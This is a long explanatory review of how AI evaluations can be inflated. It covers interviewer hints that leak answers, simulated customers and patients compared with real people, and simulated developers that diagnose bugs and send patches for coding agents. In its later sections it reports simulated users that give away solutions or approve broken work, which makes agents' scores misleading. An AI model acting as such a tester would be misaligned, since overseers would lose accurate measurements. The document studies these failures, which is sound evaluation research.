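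The researchers then read 100 of the trained model's hints and found none that revealed or implied the correct answer. This is reassuring, but 100 hints are too few to estimate the leak rate precisely. If 3% of all the model's hints leaked the answer, a random sample of 100 would still contain no leaks about 5% of the time.

For the probe, they trained three text classifiers to pick the correct option out of four. All three used MiniLM, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers. These are the percentages of correct guesses, where chance is 25%:

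| Guesser | Options only | With hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku | With hints for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | With hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed MiniLM, linear classifier | 24.6 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| Fixed MiniLM, small neural network | 25.7 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| MiniLM trained for the task | 27.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 | 30.5 |

None of the guessers did significantly better with the hint than without it. In the last row, however, the 95% confidence intervals for Claude's and GPT-5 Nano's hints reach almost 38%, so the probe could have missed a moderate leak.

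The published examples suggest that the check missed a leaked answer. One photograph shows three people in a fire department vehicle, and the options are visitors, customers, firefighters and passengers. Claude had answered "firefighters". The hint contrasted firefighters with visitors and included instructions to check for uniforms or casual summer clothes and to focus on the people, not the writing on the truck. A reader can guess from the hint alone that the answer is "visitors".

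All three published hints contrast the correct option with the one the model had wrongly chosen. If every hint did this, picking one of the two options at random would give the right answer half the time. The classifiers' accuracy stayed near 25%, so either most hints are less revealing than the examples or the classifiers were too weak to detect which options a hint mentions. Testing the hints on a capable language model, which would guess better, would help show which explanation is right.

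A stronger guesser would still miss hints that make sense only in context. In the cubic example, "check the sign" is no help to a reader who doesn't know that the interviewee has just answered −5.

The hints raised accuracy by 3.8 points for GPT-5 Nano, 6.0 for Claude and 7.7 for Gemini. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-VL-4B wrote the hints instead, the gain was at most 1.3 points, although 6.3% of its hints clearly favored one of the options. The untrained copy had never been given an answer key, so those hints reflected its own guess, which could be wrong.

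### Finding where the answer first appears

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied much longer messages. One model, the provider, solved a problem and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers cut this reasoning into ten parts and gave a weaker model, the receiver, the first part, then the first two, and so on. At each stage the receiver either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first. The researchers also identified which part first contained the correct answer.

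On AIME, the four receivers solved 16% to 46% of the problems alone, while the three providers solved 70% to 84%. When given the provider's full reasoning, the receivers scored within 0.2 points of the provider on average. An assisted score from such a test would therefore reflect almost only the provider's ability.

When the receivers had to answer immediately, they did poorly until the answer appeared in the text. Of the problems that the provider solved and the receiver eventually got right, the receiver got 94.5% right only once the answer had appeared. When the receivers could continue the reasoning, they got 88.1% right before the answer appeared. This figure probably includes problems that the receiver could solve without help, so it doesn't measure how often the receiver needed the partial reasoning.

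| Test | First correct before the full answer appeared, answering immediately | First correct before it appeared, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU Pro, multiple choice | 64.4% | not reported |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On MMLU Pro, a receiver may already know the answer or guess it. ZebraLogic's answers, by contrast, are tables of facts, such as who lives in which house, which the provider fills in gradually. By the time they first got a puzzle right, receivers that answered immediately had seen 82.8% of the correct table on average, compared with 37.7% for receivers that could reason further. A check that looks only for the complete table would therefore have missed hints that gave away most of it.

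These results suggest testing hints on hard mathematics problems by making the interviewee answer immediately after reading one. If it normally needs pages of reasoning to solve a problem but gets it right with no room to work, the answer was probably in the hint or one easy step away. This test would catch a hint like "one more than 41", but it would miss one that gives the whole method and leaves a long but routine calculation.

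The method also depends on detecting the answer correctly. For AIME, Cheng and colleagues searched for the number on its own, so if the answer was 12, the provider's mention of "12 cases" would match. For the other two tests, they used a model judge that counted only a complete answer given in one continuous statement. The judge agreed with people on all 100 examples that the researchers checked. Jangra and Muresan gave Gemma a much vaguer task, which may explain part of the difference in reliability.

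### Measuring a hint in bits

All of these tests sort hints into leaks and non-leaks, but a hint can also give away part of an answer. A natural measure is the number of bits that it supplies about the correct answer:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2\frac{\text{probability of the correct answer after the hint}}{\text{probability of the correct answer before the hint}}$$

Each bit of information from a hint doubles the probability of the correct answer. On a question with four equally likely options, a hint that rules out two wrong ones raises that probability from 25% to 50%, so it supplies one bit.

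| Hint | Before | After | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out one of four options | 25% | 33.3% | 0.42 |
| Rules out two of four options | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| Names the correct one of four options | 25% | 100% | 2 |
| Names it after the checker has rejected two options | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Names a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 100% | 9.97 |
| Misleads | 25% | 12.5% | −1 |

The prices that Wen and colleagues charged for a guide's answers are the special case in which the probability afterwards is 100%.

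The measure depends on whose probability it uses. For a guesser who can't see the question, the bits come only from what the hint reveals about the answer. The fire truck hint gives such a guesser at least one bit. For the interviewee, the bits also include the benefit of a good diagnosis. An interviewee that solves a problem in 10 of 100 tries, and in 40 of 100 after a hint, has gained two bits, but those bits could come from teaching, leaking or both.

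In code and proofs, the method largely can't be separated from the answer. A proof question usually states its conclusion, so there is no final answer to hide. If the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, the hint "assume it is a fraction in lowest terms, then show that both numbers must be even" gives away most of the proof. Similarly, many different programs can solve the same problem, but they all need a method that works. A hint that explains the method gives away most of what the task was meant to test.

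The probabilities are also hard to estimate. If an interviewee fails a programming task 100 times and then succeeds in 64 of 100 tries after a hint, the estimated starting probability is zero and the formula has no finite value. The hint supplied 6 bits if the true starting rate was 1%, and more than 12 bits if it was one in 10,000.

### The answer, the method or the hard step

The choice of test reflects a disagreement about what counts as a leak. The narrowest definition includes only hints that state or imply the final answer. Jiang and colleagues' masking program and Hou and colleagues' manual audit both use this definition. Its advantage is that two people who read the same hint will usually agree on whether it leaks the answer. But it doesn't count the hint in task S26, where the interviewer told o3-mini to use the reference solution's training method.

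A stricter rule would also ban naming the method, but ordinary teaching would be almost impossible under it.

Cheng and colleagues found that partial reasoning can help a receiver by supplying either an approach or an intermediate result. They examined 494 AIME cases in which a receiver failed without help but succeeded after reading part of the reasoning, before the answer had appeared. The text mainly supplied an approach in 235 cases and an intermediate result in 234. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. A model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked, so the counts are approximate.

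Two of their examples show why these categories don't settle what counts as a leak. In the first, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and the problem asks for which pile sizes the second player can force a win. The provider's text says that a position is losing if both moves leave the opponent in a winning position. The researchers classify this as an approach. But the solver then mostly has to work through small piles and notice the pattern, so the text may have removed the hard part.

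The second problem asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers add up to 300 and satisfy another, more complicated equation. Here the provider had already reduced the second equation to

$$100(ab+bc+ca) - abc = 2{,}000{,}000$$

The researchers classify this as an intermediate result, which sounds like more help. But the key step is still missing. Together with $a+b+c=300$, this equation is equivalent to

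$$(100-a)(100-b)(100-c) = 0$$

so at least one of the three numbers must be 100, and counting the triples becomes easy. A receiver that sees only the first equation still has to find this factorization.

Evaluators could avoid these categories by judging whether a hint does the work that the task is meant to test, but they would have to name the hard step before the interview, and different models may find different steps hard. They could locate that step with the method from Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If a receiver repeatedly fails when given the first three tenths of the reasoning but succeeds when given the first four, the fourth tenth probably contains what it couldn't do by itself. An evaluator could then check whether the interviewer's hints contain the same step.

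Any useful hint gives some information about the solution, however a leak is defined. Jangra and Muresan measured usefulness by how much better another model, Gemma 2 9B, answered with the hints than without them. Across their 18 hint-writing models, the correlation between usefulness and leak rate was above 0.7. The smallest Gemma 3 model had the lowest leak rate for hints written in advance, according to the model judge, but its hints were the second least useful.

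## Simulated customers and patients compared with real people

An interviewer that hasn't been given the solution can still make a task too easy. A simulated user is normally given a goal, such as getting a refund, but not the solution. It still guides the model under test much as an interviewer does, by answering its questions, objecting to its mistakes and deciding when the conversation is over. Three studies published in 2026 replaced the simulated user with real people to see how the results changed. Two used customers and one used patients.

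### A customer with a goal

Both customer studies use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents. The agent, which is the model being tested, works for an online shop or an airline. It has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. Another language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, using a short description of who the customer is and what they want. The simulated customer can't see the database or the agent's use of the tools. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

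In one task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out the savings. The model playing Mei is told her preferences but not which option saves more.

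A program then passes the agent if the final database exactly matches the expected one, with only the bottle returned, and the agent's messages contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions after trial runs until they were certain that only one outcome was correct. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, for example by returning the bottle before Mei had confirmed.

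A simulated customer can make the same request many times, which lets evaluators measure reliability. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, whereas acc@K counts a task as solved if any attempt does. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ trials, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over tasks. With six successes in eight trials, the chance that two randomly chosen trials both succeeded is 15/28, or 54%, while the chance that at least one did is 96%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

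### The same tasks with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, first released in March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, giving 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. Four of these models had been specially trained to imitate users or people. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so differences in the results come from the customers.

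The researchers compared the customers' messages mainly by searching for words and patterns. These are some of the differences they report, as averages per conversation:

| Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
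| Share of all words in the first two messages* | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Messages asking for clarification* | 0.8% | 0.0% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

(The rows with an asterisk come from a subset of 50 tasks.)

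In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and immediately added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

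A simulated customer that volunteers everything is the closest thing to a leaked answer in customer service, because it does part of the agent's job: finding out what the customer has left unsaid.

Simulated customers also pushed back less than real ones. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, a human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized to the agent and suggested which booking to start with. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators used accusatory language less often than people did, but they counted it across whole conversations, not just after the agent had made a mistake. Their counts therefore don't measure how simulators respond to a particular error.

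The researchers measure how closely simulated customers resemble real ones by averaging six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behavior, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers the customers' ratings of the agent. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer and more capable models were not reliably better. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

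### Did the simulators make the agent look better?

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. If the 495 human conversations are independent, the figure for people has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 14-point difference is too large to be chance, even for the highest of 31 results. A difference of 3 or 4 points could be chance.

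Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so Zhou and colleagues also group the tasks into five levels of difficulty. If $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at level $b$, and the level contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert s_b - h_b \rvert$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with a simulator, but on 80% and 40% with people. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent averages 60% with both the simulator and people, but the calibration error is 10 points because the success rates differ by 10 points at each difficulty level.

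By this measure, some simulators did about as well as people. One group of people predicted another group's results with an average error of 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was also 8.1, and two other models had errors below 9. With 31 candidates, a few were likely to do well by luck, and averaging each simulator's results over three runs also gave the simulators a small advantage. A simulator can behave more like people and still predict the agent's success less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest scores on the overall index, 60.3, because it didn't talk much like a person, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 but had a calibration error of 17.2.

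Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that simulators create an "easy mode" by cooperating and giving all the information early. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these habits one at a time. UserLM-8B complicates the explanation because it included almost twice as many identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with people. The agent also did worse with the other three specially trained models. Zhou and colleagues attribute these worse results to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

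The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on real users' messages to simulate users. Assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic users. Here too, a lower score could mean that the simulated user is realistically difficult or that it imitates users poorly, and only a comparison with real people can show which.

Real customers may be more difficult than Zhou and colleagues' participants. The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5, acting as a judge, found that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and answered the survey responsibly. This is sensible quality control for a role-playing study, but real shops also have to serve careless customers.

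### What the customers thought of the agent

After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 gave much higher scores than participants for how human the agent seemed, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also gave higher scores for whether the customer would use the agent again, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It gave slightly lower scores for whether the agent had completed the task.

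People also disagreed with the program that checks the database. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failed and in 67% of those it marked as passed. They judged the other 33% of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The program may have been right in some of these cases, since a customer may not notice that the agent chose the second-cheapest chair. Some of the disagreement comes from requests that policy forbids, where the right outcome is a refusal. The program passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said that policy had prevented completion. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and marking. Some of the 70.6% may therefore be correct solutions that the program marked as failures.

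### Which customers does a simulator resemble?

Zhou and colleagues' participants were mostly native English speakers in one country. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026). They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and included only the shop tasks.

The first experiment kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the simulated customer. Over all 115 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with a copy of itself, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator therefore changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulators.

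To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then picked three tasks at each of the six levels, from no successes to five. The simulated average on these 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. The success rate with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of these participants on the tasks it had never solved with its simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on the tasks it had solved three times out of five.

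The first of these gaps is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. If GPT-4o solves a task a fifth of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then count as one it never solves. Some of the tasks at the bottom level were surely easier than they looked, and GPT-4o would have solved them more often in another five runs with the same simulator. The overestimate on the moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain this way, but it depends on just three tasks.

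Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
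| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, although the results at individual levels were wrong. It was more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 54, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the two groups differ in race as well as dialect, we can't conclude from the study that the wording of their messages caused the gap.

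The differences in success between countries were not significant, and the calibration errors for single groups are noisy. Forty people with four tasks each produce about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of around 5 points. The evidence that simulators represent speakers of African American Vernacular English badly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the three countries.

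The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Scores with people therefore reflect the customers' mistakes as well as the agent's competence, so a lower score is not simply a more accurate measure of that competence. A company that wants to deploy the agent needs to know about both, but a researcher testing whether the agent can follow a policy may prefer the simulator.

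### Can a better prompt fix the simulator?

Both teams tried to make their simulators more realistic by changing the instructions, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

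Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to use polite phrases only once or twice per conversation. Calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, and worsened for the other two groups. In a separate test, they gave the simulator a name and a city from each country. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

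They also report that 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level after the politeness instruction, and take this as a sign that the prompt matters. Chance alone could explain many of these changes. Even if the original levels were exactly right, seven or eight of the 18 tasks would be expected to change level if the researchers ran them another five times with the same prompt.

### Patients who must decide for themselves

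In customer service, the agent carries out the task, whereas in the medical study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the person had to make the final decision. A preprint of the study appeared in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models they tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old.

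Each of the 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom read up to two of ten medical scenarios written as if they were happening to the reader. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants talked to one of the models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

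The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models. All figures are percentages:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

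The first two rows show where part of the knowledge was lost. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came after the model mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%, so participants were not good at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

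Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. The three models averaged almost the same score on level of care, 56.3%, with no patient involved.

The simulator mostly didn't show which cases give people the most trouble, which could have made it useful even though it was too optimistic. Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the participants' score on each description from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that descriptions 10 points easier for simulated patients were also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and zero or slightly negative for the conditions. These estimates are rough because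 there were only ten descriptions per model, but none suggests that the simulated patients' scores are useful for predicting people's scores.

One likely reason is that the simulated patient had the full description in its prompt and could draw on GPT-4o's medical knowledge. Telling the model to act as if it had no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. It can still identify which symptoms matter and which suggestion fits them, the two things participants found difficult.

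Bean and colleagues note that newer models may well do better on medical tests, but it is unclear whether people who use them will benefit. Their results with people can't show how current systems would do, but the comparison shows that testing with simulated patients can miss a problem that is obvious once real people take part.

### When people ask the questions

*CheckMate*, a platform from June 2023, let people question a model however they liked, whereas people in the studies above played a part that the researchers had written. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used it to test InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as assistants for proving 54 university-level theorems. Participants ranged from undergraduates to professors and didn't know which model they were talking to. They could send up to 20 messages per problem, then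 rated each reply for correctness and helpfulness. The study collected 25 entries with 261 exchanges.

Correctness and helpfulness were closely but not perfectly correlated (0.83). One GPT-4 reply contained several serious errors but still helped because it outlined a proof and named the right theorem. It would have received no credit if only the final proof had been graded.

People with little experience of AI more often pasted in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step. The same model can therefore look better or worse depending on who tests it, just as an assisted score depends on the interviewer.

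Human testers make mistakes too. Some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem themselves rated wrong answers as completely correct. An interviewer model with the reference solution would have an advantage in judging these answers. Collins and colleagues suggest having outside experts mark the conversations a second time.

The most informative parts are the interviews by three mathematicians. William Hart asked GPT-4 to show that

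$$3 = \sqrt{1 + 2\sqrt{1 + 3\sqrt{1 + \cdots}}}$$

and, when it failed, told it to remove one square root at a time, starting from the value 3, and look for a pattern. The first step gives $3 = \sqrt{1 + 2 \cdot 4}$, so the next root must equal 4. Then $4 = \sqrt{1 + 3 \cdot 5}$, so the one after that must equal 5, and so on. The hint gives away most of the idea, but GPT-4 still made algebraic errors every time it tried. Hart concluded that school algebra often held it back more than the depth of the mathematics. A hint that leaked the method was useful here because he was trying to locate the weakness, not to produce a score.

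Wenda Li tested GPT-4's understanding with a follow-up question. After GPT-4 proved a standard inequality that holds for every positive number $k$, he asked whether the proof still worked for several values, including $\sqrt{2} - 2$. GPT-4 recognized that this number is negative and that the proof no longer applied. These observations each come from one expert's conversations with a 2023 model, so they are better as examples of what a skilled interviewer can find than as measurements.

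### What people cost, and the case for simulators

Paying participants need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each person £2.25, which comes to about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in the final data, or roughly £1.20 per response. Expertise and organization were a bigger burden. They needed seven doctors to prepare the ten descriptions, and collecting the data took nearly eight weeks. A technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants, a recruitment error affected another 13, and 493 people started the study without finishing it. In MINT, people had to write useful feedback instead of just playing a patient, and their labor cost about 90 cents per message.

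The larger problem is that people have to hold new conversations for each new model. A customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so researchers can't reuse conversations with GPT-5.2 to test its successor. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, each participant spent 35 to 40 minutes on four tasks, and the results cover only one agent. A participant also can't do the same task eight times as if each were the first, so measures such as pass^8 can't be used with a single customer.

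Tests with simulators are much easier to repeat. Over three runs of all 115 shop tasks, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's success rate was between 1.2 and 3.5 points, depending on the simulator. But some of that consistency is misleading. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical description, Bean and colleagues' simulated patients always or never chose the right level of care. Real participants varied far more. Two described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test with one typical patient could easily have included only the first conversation.

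Benchmark builders still rely on simulated customers. *T1-Bench* (June 2026) uses them throughout so that tests can run without people. Zhou and colleagues want to keep simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many agents. They recommend that people then repeat a smaller set of tasks, covering every domain and both easy and hard cases, and that researchers report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and, where possible, checking them against people from different backgrounds. Bean and colleagues are stricter and want medical assistants tested with real users before anyone deploys them to the public.

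None of the three studies shows whether simulators rank agents in the same order as people do. In both customer studies, the participants talked to only one agent. A simulator that made every agent look 10 points better would still be useful for choosing between them, but one that mainly helped agents that are bad at asking questions could rank the wrong one first. The smaller human test that Zhou and colleagues recommend would help show which is happening.

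## Simulated developers compared with real coding sessions

A simulated developer can do much more of an agent's work than a simulated customer who volunteers an order number, because the model playing the developer can usually read and write code. If it finds the bug and proposes the repair, the agent only has to apply it. Three studies from 2026 compared simulated users of coding agents with the people who had worked on the same tasks. In one, simulated users took over part of the debugging. In another, people could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

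### Replaying a session with a different agent

All three studies start from recordings of people working with an agent. As in customer service, the user's original messages don't fit a new agent's replies, so the researchers turn each recording into a description of what the user wanted, and a model writes new messages from that description.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares six simulators on 351 recorded sessions by 348 people. The users were making web apps, games, design files and automated workflows, and some couldn't program. A different team recruited the 451 people who played customers.

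For the team's own simulators, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each conversation, the final files and the user's uploads, and wrote a profile of the user. The profile covers the intended product, the requirements, the user's preferences and manner, and when the user would be satisfied. Each simulator opens with the user's original request. It then receives the profile, the conversation so far, the text files in the agent's workspace and summaries of any errors.

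This is more than many real users look at. The profile can also contain part of the original agent's solution. One user asked for speech models that run on an ordinary processor, and the agent chose faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M. The profile then listed both as requirements, so the simulated user could tell a new agent which models to use.

### Reporting a symptom or repairing the cause

One real user wanted a program that draws an aiming mark over the video game Rainbow Six Siege and adapts the mark's color to the background. Early on, the user asked for a settings panel to avoid editing files. Much later, the user complained that the mark's color didn't update when the background changed from green to another color.

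OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then played this user with a new agent, using a profile that described a gamer with no coding background. In its fifteenth message, Terra wrote that `Profile.is_animated` is a property and told the agent to fix the `is_animated()` calls in `presenter.py`. Python code reads a property by its name alone, and adding parentheses tries to run the value as a function, which normally causes an error. Terra had named the cause and the file, and the repair is to delete the parentheses. Ten messages later, Terra listed the function calls that the agent should use to hide the overlay.

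Other real users in the paper passed on evidence but left the diagnosis to the agent. One sent an error message from a script for Blender, a 3D graphics program, and the agent worked out that the function `create_icosphere` expects a radius, not a diameter. If the user had explained this, the agent would have had nothing left to diagnose.

Terra had no reference solution, unlike the interviewer behind the DevAI hints, but it could find the fault by reading the agent's files. It also kept knowledge that its role was meant to exclude, as the simulated patients did.

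Across the sessions, Terra's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. This ratio doesn't show how common such messages were. If 2% of real users' messages contained code, for example, about 7% of Terra's would. The ratio is also only a rough measure of help, because it doesn't count messages that give a precise diagnosis in plain English.

### Measuring the simulator at three levels

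Zhou and colleagues give each simulator three scores from 0 to 100. The first is for ranking agents as real users do. A judge model labels the user's reactions, and each agent's satisfaction score is

$$\frac{\text{acceptances} + \text{stops} - \text{corrections} - \text{rejections}}{\text{all classified reactions and stops}}$$

The researchers compare the resulting scores of nine agents with scores from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

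The second score compares simulated users with real ones as a population. It averages four parts:

- the mix of actions, such as reporting a bug or adding a task
- five simple statistics, including message length and the share of messages with code
- how much more often users react negatively after the agent makes an error
- the share of the important information that comes from the user and not the agent

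The last of these comes closest to measuring help. If simulated users supply a share $p$ of the information and real users a share $q$, the researchers calculate the odds ratio

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

and score the simulator at 100 times OR or 1/OR, whichever is smaller. If real users supply 40% of the information and simulated ones 60%, OR is 2.25 and the score is 44. The measure still counts a choice of color and the location of a bug as one piece of information each.

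For the third score, judge models check in individual sessions whether the simulated user kept the original goal and requirements, wrote in a similar style and judged the work by the same criteria. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individual sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
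| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The simulator that behaved most like the real population was not the best at ranking agents. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, SimulatorArena's method put 30 in the same order as real users did, and the Sonnet 5 simulator put 26 in that order. Across all six simulators, the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.06, but six simulators are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

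The over-helping is also hard to see in the overall score. A code rate 3.46 times too high lowers Terra's score for the five simple statistics by about 14 points out of 100, which amounts to less than 4 points in the population column and about 1 point overall. Over-helping may lower other parts of the score too, but a reader who sees only the overall score of 64 would not suspect that this simulated user sends the agent patches.

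Simulated users can also help an agent by being too easy to please. One real user asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In the replays, one agent produced image files for the logo and banner, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its reactions hid an obvious difference between the agents.

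### Can people see the extra help?

To test their measures, Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults in Terra's instructions, one at a time. One version had to act as a "co-debugger" that diagnoses problems and proposes patches, and another had to approve broken work. Their own set of measures detected all ten faults, while sets adapted from three earlier studies detected five or six. The same team chose the faults, which somewhat favors the new measures. But the simulator that approved broken work got better combined scores on the earlier studies' measures, which is a serious failure regardless of who chose the faults.

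People also tried to identify the faulty replay in each pair, with two raters per pair. They identified the co-debugger 51% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. This suggests that a reader can easily miss technical over-helping, but the evidence is weak for three reasons:

- The published agreement rates suggest about 20 pairs per fault, so the true figure could be well above 51%.
- The normal replay in each pair also came from Terra, which already debugged more than real users.
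- The raters scored only 68% when the simulated user switched to another language after the first message, a change that nobody should miss. They may not have been reading closely or may have misunderstood the task.

The automatic persona score combines style and judgment criteria. It was higher for the normal replay than for the co-debugger in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. That is enough to detect the fault across hundreds of sessions, but not to screen individual sessions. A threshold that let through 5% of the replays with faults in goals, requirements, persona, language or role let through only 10% of the normal ones.

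### Sessions that people could not tell apart

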